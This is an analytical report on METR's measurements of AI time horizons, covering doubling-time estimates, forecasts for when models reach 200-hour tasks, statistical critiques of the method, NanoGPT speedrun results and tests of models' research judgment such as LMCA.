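METR's other 2026 tests show no sign of a slowdown. In June, METR found its results for Claude Mythos 5 consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. In September, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model, was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. Neither judgment includes a time horizon, so they offer only general support for the trend.

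### Is progress speeding up?

Progress is clearly faster than it was from 2019 to early 2025. The old doubling time of about seven months is outside the new interval. But most of the change happened before 2026, as the next table shows.

| Source | Period or models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 months |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | 6.1 months |
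| ryan_greenblatt | 2025, up to August | 4.4 months |
| METR, using TH1.1 | Models released since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 2024 to early 2026 | 3.6 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues | TH1.1 and TH2 results | 3.6 months |

The figures for separate years come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), which concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. Some people had thought progress could be faster still. Very fast progress might have produced a time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

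After METR released TH1.1, *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the new data, put growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling time of about 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024. METR's November estimate is therefore nearly the same as one an outside analyst had already made from the older tasks.

Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's "original plot". METR's first estimate was seven months, so the four-month figure probably refers to a later version of the chart. METR's data are far too imprecise to distinguish a doubling time of 4 months from one of 3.6. The November result is best seen as a continuation of the faster pace that began around 2024 or 2025.

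A forecast that Ajeya Cotra made on January 14, 2026 supports this reading. She predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Extending the 2019–2025 trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median forecast to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

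By March, Cotra thought her January forecast was too low because of Opus 4.6's result. But the November figure is only three hours above her January median. If results from TH1.1 and TH2 are comparable, her forecast has held up better than she expected.

#### Why progress sped up, and whether it will last

Reinforcement learning is a likely cause of the faster pace. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, mostly in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately worked on these two fields, which suit reinforcement learning.

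Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine learning test where models can't use external tools. Companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such setups, so the result fits the explanation. But it is weak evidence. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and an acceleration could easily go undetected with so little earlier data for comparison.

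If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, the faster pace may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing power companies use for AI. While that share is small, a company can increase the computing power it uses for reinforcement learning many times over without raising its total much, but later increases require the total to grow as well.

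METR's November estimate shows no such slowdown so far. But its interval for the doubling time extends to 4.9 months, so METR could have missed a modest slowdown during 2026. The interval also covers only chance variation in METR's method. When ErnestScribbler tried other ways of handling the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

### When would models reach METR's longest tasks?

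TH2's longest tasks take an estimated 200 hours. Going from 27 hours to 200 requires log₂(200 / 27) ≈ 2.9 doublings, and multiplying that by the doubling time gives the number of months. The next table starts from November 20, 2026, and includes the old seven-month doubling time for comparison.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 27 to 200 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 52-fold | 6 months | May 2027 |
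| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 10 months | October 2027 |
| 4.9 months | 5.5-fold | 14 months | January 2028 |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 20 months | July 2028 |

METR's simple extrapolation reaches 200 hours in July 2027, two to three months before the date in the 3.6-month row. The dates probably differ because METR starts from a different point, dating each model by its announcement. A trend that passed 27 hours around September 2026 would reach 200 hours about 10 months later, in July 2027.

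If the trend continues, the best public model would have a 50% chance of completing a 200-hour task by then. The date applies only to tasks like METR's, so it isn't a forecast of when an AI model could take over any five-week project from an experienced employee.

More reliable performance would also take longer. METR has found very similar trends for 50% and 80% time horizons. If the 80% time horizon stays four to six times shorter, or 2 to 2.6 doublings behind, it would reach 200 hours in early 2028, seven to nine months after the 50% time horizon does.

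Errors in the task lengths affect the projected date less than uncertainty about the doubling time does. If METR's experts were badly wrong and the longest tasks really take 400 hours, models would need one more doubling to reach them, which would delay the date by 3.6 months. The ends of METR's interval for the doubling time give dates eight months apart.

#### Will growth stay exponential?

All these dates assume that time horizons keep growing exponentially at a constant rate. In its March 2025 paper, METR compared an exponential curve with two alternatives, using models released since 2019. One was a straight line, where the time horizon increases by the same amount each month. The other was a hyperbolic curve, where the growth rate keeps rising and the time horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The exponential curve fit much better than either.

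That comparison supports the general shape, but it ended just before most of the speed-up. If growth had followed a single exponential from the March 2025 trend, the doubling time would have stayed near seven months. The time horizon would then have doubled about three times by November 2026, reaching seven or eight hours instead of 27. Future growth could also be faster or slower than the current trend predicts.

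METR has also considered a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and later levels off. It thinks this curve fits poorly because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that when all the data come from the early part of such a curve, tiny differences can produce very different estimates of where growth will stop. The data therefore can't show how long exponential growth will last.

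Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can complete in real workplaces. He bases this on data from inside OpenAI and Google. If he is right, models could still reach 200 hours on METR's tasks in July 2027, but that would matter less for AI research than one might expect.

Internal models might also pass 200 hours before any public model does.

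### Do models beat skilled people?

METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure, so a program that barely passes counts the same as an excellent one. A time horizon therefore doesn't directly compare a model's work with a person's.

Optimization tasks allow a closer comparison because they have no single correct answer. The worker has to make something as fast, small or accurate as possible within set limits, and a program can measure which of two working solutions is better.

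METR found that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimization tasks. This is strong evidence that they can compete with professionals on self-contained technical work. Agents also work faster, and METR thinks this is largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a whole program in one go, where a person would build it up gradually, and they look up less.

But the finding depends on which people METR tested. Only three of the new tasks have formal human baselines, so a few unusually strong or weak workers could change the result for the new tasks.

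Beating a skilled person in a timed test is also much easier than beating the best result anyone has achieved. A competition to train language models in the shortest time shows the difference.

#### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT Speedrun, a popular public competition, entrants try to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible. They can change how the model is built and how it learns, and they publish improvements for others to build on. This is a small-scale version of AI R&D, since AI companies also want to train better models with less computing power.

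Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing power and tools for training AI, tested 18 models on a version of the competition focused on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers as it learns. The models worked without human help in 153 runs. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports how much of the gap to the human record each model closed, where 0% means no progress and 100% means equaling the record.

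The next table shows some of the results. The shares after 24 hours follow from the raw scores that Prime Intellect lists.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed in the best run | Length of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
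| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 27% | 2.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

None of these models matched the human record. This is consistent with METR's finding, because a record combines the best ideas of many people over a long period, while METR compares models with individuals who have limited time. A model could therefore beat most professionals in an eight-hour test and still fall short of the record.

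The table also shows that the best agents can keep making progress for days. Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap after one day and doubled that by the end of its run. However, the runs had different lengths, so the final ranking partly reflects how long each model worked. Sonnet 5 was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol after 24 hours but finished behind it, having worked only a third as long.

The scaffold may matter too. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, closed 52% of the gap when it used Prime Intellect's own scaffold and 46% when it used one called kimi-code, even though the kimi-code run lasted a day and a half longer. Each model had eight or nine runs on average, and these are each model's best results, so a typical run would have gone worse.

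#### METR's version with a fixed budget

METR uses its own version of the competition, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. The agent again has to make a small language model train faster, but on a fixed budget. Without a limit, an agent could make up for weak ideas by running a huge number of experiments, and a high score might mostly reflect how much was spent.

METR (2026) used the test as one of five tasks to examine Claude Opus 5.5 during 10 business days of access before the model's release. It was then the main test METR used to judge that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1. METR described Mythos 5.2's performance on the test as strong.

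One task is a narrow basis for judging checkable tasks in general, even if it closely resembles real AI R&D. METR also relied on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its researchers. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication, although METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text.

Controlled tests have an advantage over news of AI breakthroughs because METR sees every attempt when it runs the test itself. In July 2026, METR (2026) discussed reports that AI systems had contributed to the public NanoGPT speedrun and other difficult optimization problems. It found these contributions hard to compare with human effort. People are also more likely to report an AI system's successes than its failures, so such reports can't show how often it would succeed.

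METR's new measure, the expenditure horizon, is meant to show when an AI agent becomes more expensive than people for the same progress. The comparison has to include human labor, computing power for experiments and the cost of running the AI model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* described the early results on the NanoGPT speedrun as underwhelming, but noted that the newest models could change that.

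Two months later, METR observed that Mythos 5.2 performed strongly on the budget version. That may be a sign of rapid improvement, but the expenditure horizon measures whether the result was worth the money, and METR's summary covers only how well the model did. An agent could produce excellent work and still cost more than a person who does the same.

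## How far can the time-horizon figures be trusted?

In November 2026, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours for the best public model and a doubling time of 3.6 months. One of these figures could be wrong while the other is right. If METR had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every model's time horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

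Published checks by METR and outside analysts support the growth rate of time horizons much better than their absolute level. Most of these checks predate TH2. Kinniment and colleagues combined results from TH1.1 and TH2, so problems that analysts found in the older suite may be larger or smaller in the new figures.

### How much depends on the choice of tasks?

In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry examined the weak points of the time-horizon calculation. He thinks the biggest source of uncertainty is which tasks happen to be in the suite. TH1.1 has about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and tasks of the same length differ in subject and messiness. The resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction, which METR's confidence intervals already allow for.

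Using more tasks narrows the interval around a time-horizon estimate. According to METR, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with TH1.0 and 2.3 times with TH1.1, which has more tasks.

Barry removed the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, to see whether they inflate the results. Most models' time horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, which has only five tasks in TH1.1. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

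A result like that could mean Opus 4.6 had seen the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimization tasks. Barry therefore suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can move an estimate.

Running each task more times can't make up for having few tasks. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, a model would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happens on 83% of tasks. After the first few attempts at a task, METR usually learns nothing new from another one.

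### Does the shape of the curve matter?

METR's formula predicts almost perfect results on very short tasks. For an agent with a 12-hour time horizon and a slope of 0.6, it predicts about one failure in 300 attempts at a one-minute task. Real agents fail easy tasks more often than that, sometimes for trivial reasons. The formula can fit these failures only by flattening the whole curve, which tends to raise a strong model's 50% time horizon and lower its 80% one.

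Barry tested this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

A similar problem affects the other end of the curve. In a METR note from January 2026, Thomas Kwa explained that a model's 80% time horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve. METR kept the simple one partly because it wanted a method people could easily understand, and partly because the 80% figure began as an afterthought.

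Barry also fitted about ten other curves to the same data. For Opus 4.6, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% time horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, he left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked its predictions against the omitted results. The most accurate predictions came from METR's own formula with a single slope for all models. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

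Barry's results suggest that METR's 80% time horizons are too low, but Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too high. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and Moss thinks METR's figures describe only a task of typical difficulty. Hard tasks lower reliability more than easy ones raise it. This disagreement is far larger than any Barry found over the 50% time horizon, so the 80% figures deserve less trust than the 50% ones.

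### How wrong could the human times be?

METR's formula treats the time a human needs for each task as exact. Barry estimated the errors in these times by comparing different people's times for the same task, and researchers' estimates with times that METR measured later. He found that 80% of timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task that METR lists as 20 hours could be a 5-hour task or an 80-hour one.

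Some of these errors cancel out, but not among the tasks with the longest listed times. A disproportionate share of those times are too high, so a model that solves the tasks gets too much credit. When Barry counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight, recent models' time horizons fell by only 10 to 15%. A few badly overestimated tasks therefore can't explain the long time horizons.

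He also tried SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), which adds more random error to the human times, measures how much the time horizon changes, and projects the trend backward to estimate the result without any error. This lowered the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. After the correction, three other curves gave estimates between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

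The correction is very uncertain. In the simulations, errors about as large as those already in the data sometimes left the time horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

Nine days after METR's November report, an outside analyst, ErnestScribbler, carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take people through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals for the time horizons by 14%. Including people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. An increase makes sense because someone who gives up after six hours would presumably have needed longer to finish.

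The human times could also all be wrong in the same direction if METR's workers were consistently faster or slower than the professionals it wants them to represent. According to the reanalysis, such an error would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 if it were as large as the typical spread between people.

The next table applies these findings to the 27-hour figure, assuming that they carry over to TH2.

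| Possible problem | Effect on the 50% time horizon | What 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | 14 to 54 hours |
| Wrong shape of curve | Down by up to 35% | As low as 18 hours |
| Random errors in human times | Down by about 30%, possibly 0 to 60% | 19 hours, possibly 11 to 27 |
| Ignoring people's failed attempts | Up by 28 to 47% | 35 to 40 hours |
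| Human times all wrong in one direction | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | 12 to 62 hours |

The reductions for the curve and the random errors are probably too large for TH2. They are based on Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was close to the limit of TH1.1, where few results constrain the curve. A time horizon of 27 hours is well below the limit of TH2. However, most of TH2's human times are estimates, which are less accurate than timed attempts.

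Some corrections would raise the 27-hour estimate and others would lower it, so there is no obvious reason to replace it with another specific number. It is better to think of the best public model's time horizon as somewhere between about one and eight working days.

### Why is the doubling time more reliable?

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. For a doubling time of 3.6 months, 10% is about 11 days.

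An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor changes the date when models reach a given level, but not the doubling time. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it would shift that date by a little over four months. Moss found that even a tenfold error in the 80% time horizons would change forecasts by no more than about a year.

An error that grows with task length is more serious, because newer models' time horizons depend on longer tasks. ErnestScribbler identified one possible bias of this kind but couldn't test it without more data from METR. METR may have given harder tasks to more capable people, who work faster, making those tasks look shorter relative to the easy ones. METR would then underestimate both the newest models' time horizons and the rate of progress.

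This bias is more likely in TH2, because METR recruited much better-paid experts for it and also relied on experts for its other time estimates. An hour of human work in TH2 may therefore represent the work of a more skilled person than an hour in TH1.1.

The hours in TH2 may not be comparable with the older ones. To show how much this could matter, the next table gives a rough recalculation of the doubling time over the 20 months since March 2025, when the best time horizon was about an hour.

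| Assumption about TH2 | 27 hours in TH1.1's terms | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| The listed times are twice what TH1.1's workers would need | 13.5 hours | 5.3 months |
| The times are comparable | 27 hours | 4.2 months |
| The experts are twice as fast as TH1.1's workers | 54 hours | 3.5 months |

This calculation uses only two models, so it exaggerates the effect of one mismatch between the suites. Still, a factor of two is well within the errors that Barry found, and 5.3 months is outside METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9. That interval may be too narrow if METR's estimates for TH2 share a common error. METR could test this by asking some of TH1.1's workers to try the easier TH2 tasks, or the new experts to try long TH1.1 tasks.

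The longest times also have no purely human-based version to compare with. Many ordinary professionals could not finish the hardest tasks however long they worked, so METR has to use experts for those tasks, which changes the standard of comparison.

The growth rate also depends on what counts as success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online analysis of METR's data, defines a model's time horizon as the longest task length at which the model is more reliable than the people METR timed. By that definition, time horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% time horizon over the same period.

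This alternative is unstable because it depends on where the model's success curve crosses the human one. When the two curves have similar slopes, a small change in either can move the crossing point a long way. METR also plays down its data on human reliability, with good reason, since its pay scheme encouraged people to give up early. The alternative still has some appeal, because people also fail at long tasks and it seems unfair to hold models to a fixed standard that people don't meet.

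### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks in TH1.1.

Nguyen and Fithian first replaced the formula's straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end, which can be steep in one place and flat in another. They required only that it never slope downward, so that longer tasks could not count as easier. They used the same spline for all 26 models. Barry had earlier tried a separate spline for each model and found no improvement, probably because there was too little data to fit each one.

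Nguyen and Fithian's second method added item response theory, a technique from exam design. If only the strongest models solve a task, it must be hard for AI, however long it takes a person. They estimated each task's difficulty this way and fitted a spline to relate difficulty to human time. They then used the spline to improve the difficulty estimates, and repeated the process until the spline and the estimates agreed.

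Both methods showed that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Outside that range, it rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The evidence for this pattern is good. Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and repeatedly predicted the results for one group from the other four. Both of their methods did better than the single-slope formula, which was the best of Barry's alternatives, on all 12 measures of accuracy. But most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The new estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, while the old and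 new curves for the strongest models are nearly the same.

The flat stretch therefore matters more for interpreting the history of AI progress than for interpreting the latest results. Part of the apparent growth in 2023 and 2024 came from models crossing a range where tasks of very different lengths were about equally hard. By March 2025, the leading model had a time horizon of about an hour and was already past that range, so the flat stretch can't explain the later growth to 27 hours.

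Difficulty could level off again among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and they saw no reason why the pattern should continue beyond that. TH2 extends to 200 hours, another 2.7 doublings. If difficulty barely rises over that range, a small improvement could quickly take models from 30 hours to 200. If it rises steeply, time horizons could appear to stall while models kept getting better. Either would make METR's projection that models will reach 200 hours in July 2027 wrong.

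### Does "exponential" depend on the scale?

A more basic objection is that no scale for AI ability has meaningful equal steps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts such scales with temperature. Going from 1°C to 2°C is the same increase as going from 2°C to 3°C, so it makes sense to ask whether warming is speeding up. But 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because 0°C isn't the absence of heat. Claims about exponential growth need both equal steps and a true zero.

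Measures of ability usually have neither. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a math test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at math, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better. Lewis thinks the same is true of footballers. Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child on a playground, but there is no natural unit for comparing the two gaps. Zidane's lead over other professionals could be far larger in championships and earnings than in speed or strength.

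Lewis applies this argument to two well-known charts of AI progress. METR's time horizons curve sharply upward, while the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, rises in a roughly straight line. Lewis argues that the charts show essentially the same trend on different scales, because a time horizon is roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on METR's tasks. Steady gains in the score would therefore produce exponential growth in the time horizon.

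Independent evidence supports this. Nguyen and Fithian's second method gives each model an ability score that doesn't refer to hours. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's figures almost perfectly, with a squared correlation of 0.996. Their own improved time horizons matched less closely. They suggest that METR's formula may be measuring general ability on the suite and only expressing the result in hours.

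Taking the hours literally as a measure of ability also gives strange results. Lewis points out that if each hour were an equal gain, the seven-hour increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. That increase was about 1.3 doublings, whereas going from one minute to Opus 4.5's 5 hours took more than 8.

Hours of human work mean something outside the test, which is why METR's March 2025 paper used them. Hours have equal steps and a true zero. At the same hourly rate, a 200-hour task costs ten times as much as a 20-hour one, whether or not any AI model exists. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such unit. Epoch AI chose the scale, and GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI changed it.

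This reply works for claims about tasks, such as the claim that the length of the software tasks models can complete half the time is growing tenfold a year. That growth doesn't imply that the models are becoming ten times as capable, because a model could multiply its time horizon several times over in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes while improving only slightly.

The reply also depends on the time a task takes humans being a good guide to how difficult it is for AI. This is generally true of METR's software tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried the same approach with tasks about understanding videos, human time and AI success had little to do with each other. Tasks in such a field can still be measured in hours, but a time horizon is a poor guide to which of them a model can do.

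Both time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index showed faster progress from 2024. Lewis thinks a flaw shared by both measures could be the cause, because people design AI tests to distinguish between the models of their day, so the tests change along with the models. If so, the agreement between the two measures is only weak evidence that progress sped up.

METR is partly protected against this because it wrote the original tasks before seeing how models did on them, and because a task's length doesn't depend on which models attempt it. But METR has since added tasks because the suite was becoming too easy for newer models. The change from TH1.0 to TH1.1 shortened the measured doubling time for models released since 2023 by about a fifth, though the models themselves hadn't changed. Some of the recorded acceleration could therefore come from changes to the tasks, although the full drop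 in doubling time, from seven months to 3.6, is much larger than a fifth.

Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. If one model reliably solves tasks that another can't, it is ahead on those tasks in hours, doublings or any other unit. The date when a model first completes half of METR's 200-hour tasks is also the same on every scale. Predicting that date is harder, because forecasters have to assume progress will continue in a straight line on some scale, and METR's choice of doublings is only one option.

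## How good is the models' judgment when success is hard to check?

Models' judgment is still worse than experts'. Besides the checkable tasks, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on work that experts have to grade. Models designed AI tests, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The newest models do better than those of a year earlier, but METR has no unit comparable to hours of human work for measuring the improvement.

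### Where judgment enters AI research

Someone starting a research project has to decide which question to pursue, which experiment would answer it and what to measure. A program can check whether the experiment ran correctly, but not whether it was worth doing.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method makes a model better at long projects, but tests the model on short questions because those are quick to score. Even if the team does everything else perfectly, it could learn nothing about long projects. It might discover the mistake only months later, when a larger model trained with the method performs worse than expected, and by then several other changes could explain the result.

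Claude Mythos 5 made this kind of mistake in METR's June tests. It chose poor measures of success, despite its strong results on software tasks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the agents that AI companies used internally early in the year. When progress was easy to verify, these agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they did significantly worse when they had to think strategically or anticipate an opponent.

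### Why reinforcement learning helps less

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt. If a coding task comes with automatic tests, a company can score thousands of attempts in the time an expert needs to read one research plan. To score a choice of research direction properly, the company would have to carry out the research for every attempt. If an expert or another model graded the plans instead, training would reward the plans the grader likes, which may not be the ones that work.

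Skills that models learn on checkable problems also may not transfer to problems that are hard to check. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) compared ten pairs of models with and without "thinking", which means reasoning at length before answering. Thinking made models better at judging philosophical arguments in six pairs and worse in three, with no difference in one. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers' best guess is that companies train thinking mainly on math and code, and that this training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may benefit more from thinking.

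A model is also harder to use after training when its work can't be checked automatically. If an agent writes a working program once in 50 attempts, its user can run 50 attempts and use tests to find the one that works, but if only one in 50 of its research ideas is good, an expert has to read them all and recognize the good one.

### Designing new tests of AI

In METR's evaluation-design task, models design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the designs. These researchers design such tests for a living and would use the new ones themselves, so their scores are more informative than those of hired graders with a checklist. But they all work for METR, and another organization might want different tests.

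METR rated the performance of some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America reported that a year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". Faisal calls this promising but not the same as usable, since a design can be competent and still offer METR's staff nothing they want.

METR found no useful designs, which is stronger evidence that they are rare if it graded many. If a share p of a model's designs is useful, the chance of seeing none among n designs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. That limit is about 26% for 10 designs and 3% for 100. Even a 3% success rate could be valuable, but only if experts had time to read about 33 designs for each useful one.

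### Rating philosophical arguments

METR's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 included Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a collection of arguments with expert ratings. A model reads a short text that defends a position, then rates an argument against it. Nobody can look up whether a moral theory is correct, but people who disagree about the theory can often agree on whether a particular objection is relevant and sound.

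*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. The topics include philosophy, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. The team works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and at Anthropic.

#### An example

One text in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible:

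1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie really ought to marry her.

One objection to this text is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection fails because the premise only states what someone believes. Three experts rated the objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, called it excellent and gave it 0.9.

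A better response is to dispute the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, and that is a moral claim. The same experts rated this argument 0.95, 1 and 1. Cooper and colleagues say Opus 4 made a fairly typical mistake, reaching a wrong conclusion without much thought.

#### How the score works

Experts rate each argument on seven dimensions, including how central its target is to the position, how successfully it attacks that target, and whether its claims are correct. The LMCA score uses only the overall rating. According to Epoch AI, it is the Pearson correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100:

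score = 100 × Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is the model's rating of an argument, y is the experts' average rating of it, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y over all the arguments. The score is high if the model rates an argument above its own average when the experts rate it above theirs. Random ratings would score about 0.

The next table applies the formula to four arguments with invented ratings.

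| Argument | Experts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **Score** | | **100** | **27** |

Model A rates every argument 0.2 too high but gets a perfect score, because the formula ignores a constant difference. Model B agrees exactly with the experts on three arguments but makes one mistake like Opus 4's and scores only 27. In the real dataset, one mistake among 1,461 arguments would hardly change the score.

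Even a model with excellent judgment wouldn't score 100, because the human ratings contain errors. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 85, based on how much experts agree with each other.

#### How far behind are the models?

Cooper and colleagues published a direct comparison between human experts and GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025. Emery Cooper had rated nearly every argument in the dataset, and they measured how far the ratings from GPT-5 and three other experts were from hers. This distance runs from 0 to 1 and combines all seven dimensions, usually with half the weight on the overall rating.

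| Other expert | Arguments rated by both experts | Other expert's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5's ratings were 28 to 50% further from Cooper's than the other experts' were. Even so, Cooper and colleagues thought the top models were already getting close to expert performance.

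The comparison may overstate how often human experts agree with Cooper, since all three worked with her on the dataset. A philosopher from outside the team might agree with her less often than GPT-5 does. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters could have produced different results.

A model could also get a good score partly by recognizing writing style, because language models wrote many of the dataset's weak arguments, while the long arguments that the team wrote are almost always strong. This possible shortcut makes METR's finding that models still fall short of people more convincing.

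### Doing open-ended research

Sunlight is a METR task that tests how well an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it. It is closer to a researcher's job than LMCA, because the agent has to find its own material and make its own argument instead of rating someone else's.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, LMCA and the budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun over 10 business days. Anthropic let METR see the model's reasoning, which is useful for judgment tasks because an agent's report can make a poor choice look like the obvious one, while its reasoning may show which alternatives it considered.

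These tests only supplemented METR's main evidence, much of which came from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), an interview with a staff member and answers to a questionnaire. METR also used its own knowledge of earlier models and trends. Even a large set of benchmark scores can't replace direct tests of judgment if most of the benchmarks have answers that a program can check.

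Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and adds that external testing was consistent with this. Anthropic, unlike outsiders, can watch its models at work every day. But Opus 5.5 could fall far short of replacing these employees for reasons other than poor judgment, such as unreliability on long projects.

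### Why is a trend hard to establish?

Matt Putz of METR expects trends on judgment tasks to remain hard to establish. He told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are by nature "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR also has few such tasks, so one unusual task could change the overall results.

Adding more would take a lot of expert time. In LMCA, rating a short argument takes 5 to 15 minutes. To check the ratings, four to six experts independently rated 52 arguments and then discussed them in two meetings totaling 7 to 8 hours. If everyone attended, the meetings alone took 28 to 48 hours of expert time, or roughly half an hour to an hour per argument. A research report or a design for a new test takes far longer to assess, and graders may have to build the test to find out whether it works.

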